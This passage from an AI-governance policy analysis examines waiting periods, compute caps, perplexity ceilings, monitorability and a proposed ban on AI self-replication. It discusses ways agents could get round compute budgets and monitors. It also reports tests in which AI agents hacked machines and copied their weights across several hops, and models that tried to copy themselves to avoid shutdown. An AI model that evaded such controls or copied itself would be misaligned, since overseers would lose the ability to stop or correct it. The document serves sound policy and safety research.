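After the 14 days, the model can by default start work on its successor, even if nobody has written a report, signed anything or said that the examination went well. It would be easy to write a rule that ends the wait only when a named person has received the results and approved the model for capability research. Amodei's proposed law would do part of this by requiring a risk assessment each time a company starts using a new frontier model internally, and by letting an agency extend the wait. But if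 the wait ends unless the agency acts, a slow or understaffed agency will let models through without having looked at them.

### Critics who think it too weak

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues that 14 days is too short. If there are six more generations before Anthropic can no longer stop its own AI, and no progress happens during the waits, the policy delays that point by 6 × 14, or 84 days. Häggström thinks both assumptions are generous. On the same assumptions, waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to between a year and a year and a half, but he objects that Amodei won't adopt those unless competitors have to as well. He argues that a company that may be on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay this, whatever its rivals do.

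Lifland is friendlier to the idea. He calls waiting periods promising and the 14-day trial "non-negligible", partly because it gives the company practice, but he would make the legal period longer. He also thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. He would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate that agreement.

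In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the standard that Anthropic wants others to copy "woefully inadequate" and worries that mandatory tests and audits would lack enforcement. He adds that companies haven't given embedded evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. An evaluator who can't see which jobs a new model runs can't tell whether the company is observing the waiting period.

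Amodei answers that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz replies that the essay doesn't explain why Amodei thinks Anthropic can do it safely, or why it would find out in time if it couldn't. Amodei also says that even a limited delay, such as the trial's 14 days, prevents a new model from starting on the next generation at once. This is true, and preventing that immediate start may be most of what the trial achieves for now.

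A longer wait may slow progress less than either side assumes. If a 60-day wait sets progress back ten days, as in the example above, Anthropic could try 30 or 60 days on its own without falling far behind. But the same calculation also supports the critics, because the wait would delay the danger by only about ten days.

### Critics who fear the regulator

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that the plan's weak point is whoever enforces it. According to Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who would hold a kill switch over it. He also expects companies that can afford large legal teams to write the rules and shut others out. Tech Trenches adds that a company that has just raised $81 billion on the stock market can afford testing, evaluators and a long wait much more easily than a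 smaller company trying to catch up.

Amodei partly anticipates this. He wants decisions to block a model to follow a well-defined administrative process, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply.

A fixed wait is less open to abuse than most licensing because the length is the same 60 days for every company. If the law measured "significantly greater capabilities" against the best existing model, a smaller company could catch up without waiting. Le Pogam's worry applies more strongly where officials have discretion to define the frontier, decide what counts as safety work, or extend the wait for one company but not another.

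In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose two useful tests for such rules. The rules should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies, or create a regulator that others could easily misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies. Anthropic's voluntary trial fails the first test by design, since only the company that waits is put at a disadvantage. A law would fix that within the United States, but it would make the second test harder to pass.

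### Would rivals gain?

Other American companies could gain quickly if only Anthropic waits. Amodei called his six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Google has shown no sign of slowing. Freedom Bunker counts four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. The risk of losing ground to competitors is the best argument for a law, since a wait that applies to every US developer would leave their order roughly unchanged.

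A waiting period doesn't bind Chinese developers. In his September essay, Amodei accepted that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about six to seven months behind the United States, and estimates that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't learn from American released models, proven methods and published ideas. On that view, slowing the US would also slow China. ChinaTalk concludes that restricting computing power, or the use of AI to automate research, would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it.

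Lifland's estimates support the same conclusion. Even if China didn't slow down at all, a delay of two to five months would fit within a lead of six to seven months. The margin isn't large, and it would disappear if an agency extended the wait a few times or if the true delay were at the high end of his wide range.

Qian, a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, doubts that any lead over China would feel large enough for the US to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, she describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would make slowing down safe, and getting no clear answer. She argues that the obstacle is largely fear, which people reinforce by citing selective evidence of Chinese progress. If she is right, a law that delayed the waiting period until the US had a comfortable lead might never take effect, so it would be better for the law to specify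 the number of days and the starting date.

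## Can limits on training runs hold as training gets cheaper and runs multiply?

A waiting period restricts when a new model may help with research, but not how many training runs a company starts or how large they are. Four other kinds of limit restrict the number or size of runs.

- A ceiling on one run forbids any run that uses more than a stated amount of computation.
- A shared budget restricts the total computation of all the runs that AI agents start.
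- An authorisation rule lets a run start only after a named person has approved it.
- A capability ceiling forbids training a model past a stated level of ability, however little computation it takes.

Computation is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as multiplications. Suppose a company's agents want to start 1,000 training runs of 10²¹ FLOP each. A ceiling of 10²² FLOP per run stops none of them. A shared budget of 10²³ FLOP stops them after the first hundred. A rule that every run must be authorised requires 1,000 approvals, which would take a team that handles ten a week almost two years. A capability ceiling has no effect until one of the resulting models is found to exceed it.

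### Which of these limits exist?

The compute thresholds in EU, California and New York law trigger duties for developers but do not limit how large a model they may train. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk (Gomes 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*) and places extra obligations on its developer. California and New York likewise use training compute to decide which developers must meet duties such as publishing safety plans and reporting incidents. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds the same pattern in the UK's non-statutory code and in a since-revoked US executive order that required reports above 10²⁶ FLOP.

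The actual caps are in treaty proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the strictest of these. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if companies build it with current methods. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring from 10²² FLOP. The ban would cover new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, but people could keep using existing ones.

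A second proposal, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), describes a "compute pause button" that would make very large runs technically difficult as well as illegal. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares these two proposals with six others. Of those six, only *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre) also give numbers.

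| Proposal | Largest run allowed | Licensing or monitoring from | Limit on a cluster's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for post-training | 10²² FLOP | None, but monitoring above 16 H100 chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | Not given | Not given |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP per second |

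A speed limit on training runs gives people time to react. At 10²⁰ FLOP per second, a run takes 116 days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, and at 10¹⁹ FLOP per second it takes over three years.

Four of the eight proposals would require an authority's approval before training. Inside companies, people already approve the largest runs. The shared budget has had less attention in treaty proposals and law. The thresholds that Ansari compares apply to the computation used for a single model, so they can't limit the total used for many. Clymer and colleagues come closer by recommending that developers be able to detect agents starting unauthorised runs.

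OpenAI proposed common capability ceilings in November 2026 but did not give a number for them. Its own framework already includes a voluntary version, because a Critical rating triggers a halt.

### Enforcing a limit inside a company

Every large computing cluster has a job scheduler, a program that decides which jobs run on which chips and when. A budget for agents could work like a job scheduler.

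1. An agent asks for a run and states the code, the number of chips and the longest time it may take.
2. The scheduler multiplies chips by time. An H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 1,000 of them do about 3.5 × 10²² FLOP in a day.
3. If the agents' common account has enough left, the scheduler deducts the amount and starts the job. Otherwise the job waits for a person.
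4. The scheduler ends the job when its time runs out, and refunds whatever the job didn't use.

Existing technology is enough for all of this. Slurm, an open-source scheduler common on supercomputers, can already cap the total chip time used by a group of accounts. The budget also stays the same whether 300 or 30,000 agents draw on it, so it works better than the other limits as the number of runs grows.

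The hard part is deciding which runs the agents started. If an agent writes an experiment and a researcher launches it, the run might count as the researcher's. A company could count every run toward the agents' limit unless a person had chosen that particular experiment, and also count any job started by an agent's job. Agents also mustn't be able to change the scheduler's settings, borrow a person's login or rent chips elsewhere. After the break-in at Hugging Face, no company should assume that its agents will stay within limits that exist only in software they can reach.

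Managers can raise the budget whenever it becomes inconvenient, and the scheduler will then enforce the new one. An outside assessor would therefore need to see the history of changes to the budget as well as the job log.

### Enforcing a limit from outside

An outside authority can't rely on a scheduler that the company controls, so the treaty proposals would track chips instead. Advanced chips are easier to count than algorithms because few companies can make them. TSMC fabricates almost all of the most advanced ones, using machines that only ASML makes, and three companies produce the fast memory the chips need. An authority could register each chip at the factory and track it to a data centre.

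Finding the chips that companies have already sold is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but has located facilities holding only 15% of them, though it looked only for large sites. Most data centres that draw over 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, can be identified in satellite images by their cooling equipment. One image classifier found every site of that size in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. A cluster of 100 H100s is small enough to fit in a shipping container.

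At the speed assumed above, a hidden site with 1,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, MIRI's maximum, in about a month, and a run ten times larger in ten months. Satellite monitoring alone therefore could not enforce MIRI's cap, while breaking a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would require a site that is very hard to hide. Hidden sites are a lesser problem with the well-known AI companies, because everyone knows where their main data centres are, but knowing the location doesn't reveal what the chips are doing.

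One answer is to build the limit into the chip. Under offline licensing, a chip would do only as much work as a signed licence allowed, then stop until it received a new one. Other designs would restrict how fast chips can exchange data, which would make it harder to combine many of them for one run. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare such measures to payroll tax, which an employer withholds before anyone can decide not to pay. They acknowledge that some of their mechanisms are not ready, especially those that require hardware changes.

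Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are the most ambitious version. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second "guarantee" processor that could prove what the chip had done and block work that broke the agreed rules. *Part III* of a series on the idea (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses how rival countries might come to trust such a device. For example, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two disagreed. The paper also proposes thorough tests on a random one in 1,000 finished devices. If 1,000 devices had been compromised, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them.

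| Measure | What exists | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Spending quota | Schedulers that cap a group's chip time | Outside checks on the quota |
| Chip registry | Estimates of who owns most chips | A compulsory register with locations |
| Metering | Cloud bills based on chip-hours | Reliable separation of training from other work |
| Offline licensing | Published designs | Use as a limit on training |
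| FlexHEG | Commercial security modules and open-source parts | A trusted complete device, and oversight of its production |

Aarne and Petrie expect that existing commercial security modules would often not withstand a government determined to break them, because their makers designed them for lower stakes and in a hurry. They also note that someone who wanted to break rules on fine-tuning might need to compromise only a few chips, whereas an illegal large run would require compromising many. Hardware limits are therefore weaker against small runs than large ones, and more efficient methods shift work from large runs to small ones.

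### How fast does a fixed cap erode?

Researchers use the term "effective compute" for the computation in a run multiplied by the gain from more efficient methods. If methods become $g$ times more efficient each year, a run capped at $C$ FLOP has, after $t$ years, an effective compute of $C g^t$. It yields what ten times the computation yielded before after

$$t_{10}=\frac{\ln 10}{\ln g}\ \text{years}$$

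| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until a capped run yields ten times as much | Time until it yields a hundred times as much | Cap needed after two years to match 10²⁴ FLOP today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 2.8 × 10²² |
| 16 times | 0.8 years | 1.7 years | 3.9 × 10²¹ |

In the last row, the cap would have to fall within two years to less than half the level at which MIRI's proposal begins to monitor runs. The proposals' caps differ by a factor of a thousand, but that is only about six years of progress at threefold annual growth, and two and a half years at sixteenfold.

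Scher and colleagues take the threefold figure, a historical average, from a 2024 analysis by Ho and colleagues. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues credit the transformer, the architecture that underlies today's language models, with a 7.2-fold gain, equal to almost two years of average progress.

Efficiency may well be improving faster now, because METR doesn't attribute the rough doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress to faster growth in training compute. Suppose computation and efficiency had each been tripling every year, so that effective compute grew ninefold, and that benchmark scores rise by a fixed amount each time effective compute doubles. Progress at twice the old pace would then require effective compute to grow 81-fold a year. If computation still tripled, efficiency would have to grow 27-fold. Efficiency would have to grow about sixfold if progress sped up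 1.3 times, the low end of METR's range, and about sixteenfold if it sped up 1.75 times.

That calculation is crude and counts better post-training as efficiency, but it suggests that six and sixteen aren't outlandish rates to plan for. Falling prices are a poor guide to the rate, although people often cite them. Gomes quotes Epoch AI's finding that the price of running a model at a given level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, and those prices also reflect cheaper chips and competition between sellers.

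An authority could lower the cap as methods improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel do this whenever a model matches earlier results with less computation. To keep the effective compute of a capped run from doubling, the panel would have to act every seven or eight months if training efficiency grew threefold a year, and every three months if it grew sixteenfold. It would also act late, because it would learn of a better method only after someone had used it.

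Lowering a threshold also increases the work of approving runs. If a lab does ten times as many runs for each tenfold drop in size, as one would roughly expect if it tries ideas on small models first, cutting the threshold to a third triples the number of runs that need approval. If the threshold falls that far in a year, a team that can handle ten runs a week and now receives five would then receive 15 a week, so an authorisation rule would create the same backlog as other human review.

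MIRI proposes slowing the growth in efficiency by restricting research on AI algorithms. Inspectors would check that permitted runs used only approved methods. Scher and colleagues think the restrictions are feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough to interview. They call the restrictions regrettable and want them to be as narrow as possible. However, once AI agents can test ideas too, the number of skilled people becomes a weaker guide to how much research is going on. Scher and colleagues recognise this, and aim to stop training before AI can automate AI research. They say that afterwards governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them.

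### Ways around a limit on one run

The simplest way around a ceiling is to split the training into several runs. With a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer could train for 9 × 10²³ FLOP, save a checkpoint, and start a new "run" from it. Ten such runs would total 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The rule should therefore count all the computation along a model's lineage, which is easy to add up from a good provenance record.

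Small experiments are harder to deal with. If agents use 1,000 runs of 10²¹ FLOP to find a training method that is three times as efficient, they use a total of 10²⁴ FLOP. The final model can then start from random weights, so no chain of checkpoints links it to the experiments. A shared budget counts these runs, which is a good reason to have one alongside the ceiling.

A limit on training compute is hard to apply to distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's answers. Suppose the ceiling is 10²⁴ FLOP, the teacher was trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, and the student uses 10²³ FLOP. The student is far below the ceiling if only its own training counts. Including the teacher's training would put the student, and any model that learned from a web page the teacher wrote, about a hundred times over the ceiling. A compromise would be to count the computation used to generate the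 training data, but a teacher with 100 billion parameters needs only about 2 × 10²³ FLOP to write a trillion tokens, so the student would still be under the ceiling. A treaty that lets people keep using large existing models would therefore have to control training on their outputs separately.

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. Much of the computation goes into producing the attempts, which from outside the chip looks like ordinary use of a finished model. A meter that counts only weight updates would miss most of the computation. MIRI's separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training addresses this in principle, but inspectors would have to distinguish training attempts from ordinary use, and the same attempts could be both if a company trains its coding agents on their daily tasks.

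A developer can also make up for less training by using more computation afterward, which limits on training don't restrict. Ansari gives the example of an ability that normally takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training but might need only 10²⁴ if the model can reason for longer or make many attempts at each question. Some harmful changes need almost no computation. Gomes cites experiments by Qi and colleagues in which fine-tuning on ten examples, for less than 20 cents, compromised a model's safety training.

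Despite these gaps, a ceiling on large runs is worth having. Someone has to train the teacher model before anyone can distil it, and a large pretraining run is expensive, slow and comparatively visible. Ansari regards training thresholds as a useful first screen for deciding which models need closer attention. That seems about right, though thresholds can't be used to identify which of many small runs matter.

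### OpenAI's capability limits

A limit on capability does not erode as training gets cheaper, because it applies to a model however little its training cost. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed such a limit on 22 November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, extended the idea in a company post, according to NDTV Profit (2026). They want to limit how intelligent AI may become relative to people, and the limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. OpenAI thinks perplexity, used alongside other evaluations, is the most promising basis for its proposed capability thresholds.

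Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability $p_i$ to the token that actually comes next. Over $N$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

If a model gives the three tokens of a short passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4. This means its average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. OpenAI reports the natural logarithm of perplexity, which is 1.39 in this example.

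| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

(The typical probability is the geometric mean.) Pachocki argues that the main abilities of each generation emerged from progress on this one number, even though the differences look small. He also says it wasn't clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. This unpredictability is his reason for wanting a ceiling, but it also makes it hard to set one by reasoning about the dangers just above it.

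The measure has practical advantages over a test of skills. Engineers can calculate it at every checkpoint with little compute, so a company could stop a run as it reached the limit instead of finding out afterwards. Unlike a benchmark, it stays useful once models can answer all the questions. It would also register an "avalanche" of AI-discovered advances in pretraining, which a FLOP cap would miss entirely. Pachocki fears this development most and thinks it is conceivable as soon as 2027. He says AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of OpenAI's most recent models.

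### What perplexity misses

Perplexity doesn't reflect most of what happens after pretraining. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite being almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from post-training and from teaching models to reason at length. Pachocki concedes that such reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without improving its score. Reinforcement learning is therefore even harder to restrict with a perplexity limit than with a limit on computation, which could at least be based on a count of chips.

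A better score doesn't always mean a more accurate model either, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves. Suppose two models each choose between two options ten times. The first is right nine times, giving the right option a probability of 90% each time, but on the tenth it gives the right option only 0.01%. The second is right eight times, giving the right option 60% each time, and gives it 30% the other two times. The first model is more accurate, but its log-perplexity is worse (1.02 against 0.65) because confident mistakes raise log-perplexity so much.

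Scores from different companies are hard to compare. Models divide text into tokens differently, and longer tokens are harder to predict. If two models assign the same total probability to a passage, but one divides it into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their log-perplexities might be 0.8 and 1.0. Measuring per byte of text would fix this. The choice of text is a bigger obstacle, since Pachocki's figures come from OpenAI's internal code. Microsoft has reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on the same data, with OpenAI's permission and the same tokenizer, so comparison is possible when companies cooperate. But unless all the test code is old, OpenAI's own models may have written some of it, and they would probably predict that code more easily.

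A ceiling would also give companies a reason to make a model look slightly worse than it is, whereas on a leaderboard they want the best score they can get. A company could, for instance, leave some code out of pretraining and teach the model to program later. The model would then stay within the limit on a code test while its other abilities grew. The test would need varied text that developers couldn't prepare for, and an outside body would have to run it on the model's weights.

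Some of the text is inherently unpredictable, so no model's score can reach zero, and nobody knows the lowest score possible. If it is 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38% of the avoidable error, but if it is 0.30, the same step removes only 13%. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though he notes that OpenAI admits the amount of test data is small.

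These faults are reasons not to use perplexity alone, and OpenAI doesn't propose doing so. A sensible combination would use a perplexity limit for pretraining, a compute budget for reinforcement learning, and tests of dangerous skills on the finished model. Development would stop at whichever limit was reached first. Each limit would cover some of what the others miss, but a company could still dispute any of them. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date.

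### Monitorability as the first condition

OpenAI wants the conditions for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. Monitorability is how well people and automated monitors can tell what a model is doing and why. Today's monitors mostly read a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, and Pachocki gives a successor to these monitors as an example of the milestone. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites Reuters' observation that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it, or who would verify it.

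Monitorability is a good first condition because most of the other safeguards depend on it. A company can't enforce a budget on agents whose actions it can't follow, and it can't trust test results from a model that hides what it is doing. The condition also gives companies a reason to improve their monitoring, since doing so would let them continue. If all companies faced the same limit, the leader would have to stop first, and the others could catch up while it waited. The leader would therefore have the strongest incentive to improve monitoring, but also to claim too early that its monitoring was good enough.

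A usable condition might require monitors to catch a stated share of sabotage attempts that an outside team had planted among ordinary tasks. If they caught all of 300, the true miss rate would probably be below 1%, at least for that kind of sabotage. The perplexity limit applies before reinforcement learning, but the developer would have to run the monitoring test afterward, on the version it intends to use. Reinforcement learning changes how a model reasons and what it writes down, so a checkpoint that was easy to monitor when pretraining stopped just short of the limit might become hard to monitor a few weeks later.

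## What would a ban on AI self-replication forbid, and could it be enforced?

A ban on self-replication would forbid AI systems from making working copies of themselves without human approval. The ban mainly concerns extra copies of an existing model, but most of the proposals mix it with limits on training runs, which concern new models.

The best-known version of such a ban comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between scientists from China and other countries. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao agreed on a list of red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) states that without "explicit human approval and assistance", no AI system should be "able to copy or improve itself". The rule covers both exact copies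 and new systems of similar or greater ability. The next day the scientists presented the list to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic according to the hosts' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

The ban's scope depends on whether "able" refers to a model's skills alone or also to its surroundings. A model may have all the skills it needs to copy itself and still be unable to, because it can't reach its own weights. A rule based on skill alone would forbid models that are already in wide use, while one that also considers surroundings would let a company comply by containing the model. "Assistance" also requires more than approval, so a person who approves a copy but lets an agent do all the work has not assisted.

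### From Beijing to Congress

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a diplomatic campaign launched on 22 September 2025, asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 (*Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement*, 2025). One of its examples is a ban on developing or deploying systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. This wording drops "assistance" and doesn't cover small improvements. However, the campaign doesn't endorse any specific red line, and it leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. The achievements it lists since the launch include workshops and conferences but no agreement between governments.

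The EU's AI Act lists models that copy themselves, and models that train other models, among the possible systemic risks. The list appears in a recital, a passage that explains the law but doesn't bind anyone by itself.

The U.S. bill that comes closest to regulating copying is the House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would require large developers to be able to shut down their systems, and would let the government order a shutdown after a serious incident. One such incident is a system pursuing an unintended goal, for example by gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. The bill doesn't mention copying, so if an agent already had permission to handle its weights, as a research agent might, copying them elsewhere would fall only under the more general wording about unintended goals.

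Two other bills are mainly about gathering knowledge. Rep. Sherman's *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act* calls for methods to monitor and prevent self-replication by AI systems. S. 2938, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, would require a plan for federal oversight that summarises, among other things, what tests have found about self-replication.

Other proposals deal with self-improvement. Sponsors introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in both chambers in September 2026, but it has not become law, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The bill would outlaw any system with one of six "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that today's models already have this trait by the sponsors'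 own account, and that the bill never defines recursive self-improvement. Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna has planned a narrower bill that would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. The mildest proposal would only monitor how well frontier systems can do AI research on their own, according to Office of Rep. Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*.

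### Four acts under one name

These texts run together at least four different acts, all of which already have an ordinary, harmless version.

| Act | What changes | Ordinary version |
|---|---|---|
| Copying one's own weights to another machine | Where the model can run | A backup in a second data centre |
| Starting more instances of oneself | How many copies run at once | Extra servers at a busy hour |
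| Altering oneself | The model's weights, memory or tools | A fine-tuning run |
| Training a different successor | Which model comes next | Much of the research at an AI company |

The dangers differ as well. If a copy runs on a machine outside the company, the company can no longer switch the model off. Extra instances inside the company can still be switched off, but they use computing power and give monitors more to watch. A model that alters itself may no longer be the model that testers examined. Training a successor can pass on unwanted traits, even if the older model never runs again.

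*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) shows that the distinction between copying and training also matters for evolution. Hintze tested several ways for a language model to reproduce, including copying and mutating its own weights and teaching a "child" from text it had generated. Small models could reproduce and evolve in principle, and they adapted to narrow niches. But selection also lowered their mutation rates, and a language model, unlike any organism, can lower its rate to zero, which leaves a population of exact copies with no variation for selection to act on. Uncontrolled copying would therefore produce many instances of one model, while uncontrolled training of successors could change what the models are like.

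Researchers who measure self-replication don't agree on a definition either. The benchmark *SOCK* (2025) requires a running copy that persists and a model that can replicate in different computing environments. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) requires an agent to deploy a complete working replica, including its weights, its application code and the software it runs in, on other machines without human supervision. Under both definitions, an agent that sent its weights to a stranger's server would not have replicated until a copy ran there. That makes sense for measuring a skill, but a legal rule should apply earlier, because whoever holds the weights can start the model at any time.

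### Testing a draft rule

A law that barred AI systems from copying themselves without a person's approval would be hard to apply to everyday operations.

A data centre starts 50 more instances of a model each morning when customers log on and stops them at night, without a person approving each one. The AI system hasn't copied itself if an ordinary program does this, but it has if the company gives the job to an AI agent running on the same model. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* uses almost the same task, balancing the load between servers, to test whether agents replicate themselves. A ban on self-replication therefore needs standing approvals, in which a person decides in advance which machines the agent may use, how many copies it may run, and until when.

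A backup copies a model's weights to a second place without running them. A ban with a list of approved destinations would allow backups but forbid an agent to send the weights anywhere else.

An agent that starts sub-agents usually moves no model weights, because the same servers handle the extra conversations. Requiring a person to approve every sub-agent would make sub-agents almost useless, but limiting how many each agent may start is a poor substitute, because the total can still grow quickly. If every agent may start ten others, and this can happen three times in a row, one agent becomes 1,111 (1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000). The limit should apply to the whole tree of agents. Sub-agents should also stop when the job ends and have no more permissions than the agent that started them.

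An agent may write and launch the script for a fine-tuning run if a person has signed an approval. The approval should cover only the exact code, data and parent checkpoint that the person saw. Otherwise the agent could change the data afterwards and still have a valid approval.

The draft also misses the case where an agent breaks into a machine and installs a different model there, perhaps one that anyone can download. The agent hasn't copied itself, and if the installed model is weaker, the agent hasn't created a system of similar ability either, so the Beijing wording might not apply. An agent that runs on a company's servers can also copy only its instructions and tools to a new machine and keep calling the original model over the internet. If the company notices, it can stop this by cutting off the account.

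A better draft would forbid the company from letting an AI system place any model's weights on a machine, or start a model there, unless a named person has approved the machines, the maximum number of copies and the time period. Work started elsewhere through the company's own servers would need the same approval. This rule would not depend on what counts as "itself".

### What have tests shown?

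In December 2024, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two openly published models, from Meta and Alibaba, could already copy themselves. Meta's model produced a live, separate copy in five of ten trials, and Alibaba's did so in nine of ten. In 2025, the team tested 32 AI systems and found that 11 could copy themselves, including one with only 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer.

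The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) measures how much of the replication process a model could manage in more realistic conditions. It divides the process into obtaining resources, getting the weights out, setting up a copy on new computers, and keeping it running there, and tests these with 86 tasks in 20 families. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of five models tested, solved more than half of the tasks within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families, but in only nine when counting just the hardest variants. The models could rent computers from cloud companies, but had trouble passing identity checks and keeping copies running reliably. The team concluded that the models didn't yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

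The institute later reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years, in controlled settings. Each test covers only part of the process. If a model had a 60% chance at each of the four stages and the stages were independent, it would complete all four in 13% of attempts. Ten independent attempts would raise the chance of at least one success to 75%, but each failure would also give someone a chance to notice the attempt.

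In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), from the research group Palisade, an AI agent broke into another computer, copied its own weights there and started a working replica. The replica then did the same to another machine, and the chain reached three hops. Palisade claims this is the first demonstration of the full sequence, including the break-in.

The researchers also tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, giving them an open Qwen model to install instead of having them copy their own weights. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts, well ahead of GPT-5.4. That rate can't be multiplied to estimate success along a chain of copies, because the new machine runs Qwen, which has to make the next hop.

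### The objection that the tests were too easy

Critics can reasonably say that laboratory tests remove the obstacles that matter most in practice. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* makes this point about earlier work, including that of Pan and colleagues, in which the agents already had access to the machine they were copying to. In Palisade's own experiment, the agents had to gain that access themselves, but the model weights were still available from the start. The developers of the most capable models keep their weights secret, so a model would first have to get past the company's security to copy itself.

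Hardware is another obstacle. The Qwen model that Opus installed has 122 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 244 gigabytes, which requires at least four H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Whoever pays for those machines might well notice that they are in use. Transferring the model is quick, taking about half an hour on a one-gigabit connection. *SOCK* also found in 2025 that models lost track of what they were doing over longer periods and that groups of agents made poor decisions. Better models tend to reduce problems of this kind.

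Most of these tests also measure whether a model can copy itself when told to, not whether it would do so unprompted. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, who refers to controlled tests in which advanced models tried to copy themselves onto outside servers to avoid being shut down. An attempt in a controlled test is much weaker evidence than an attempt in ordinary use would be.

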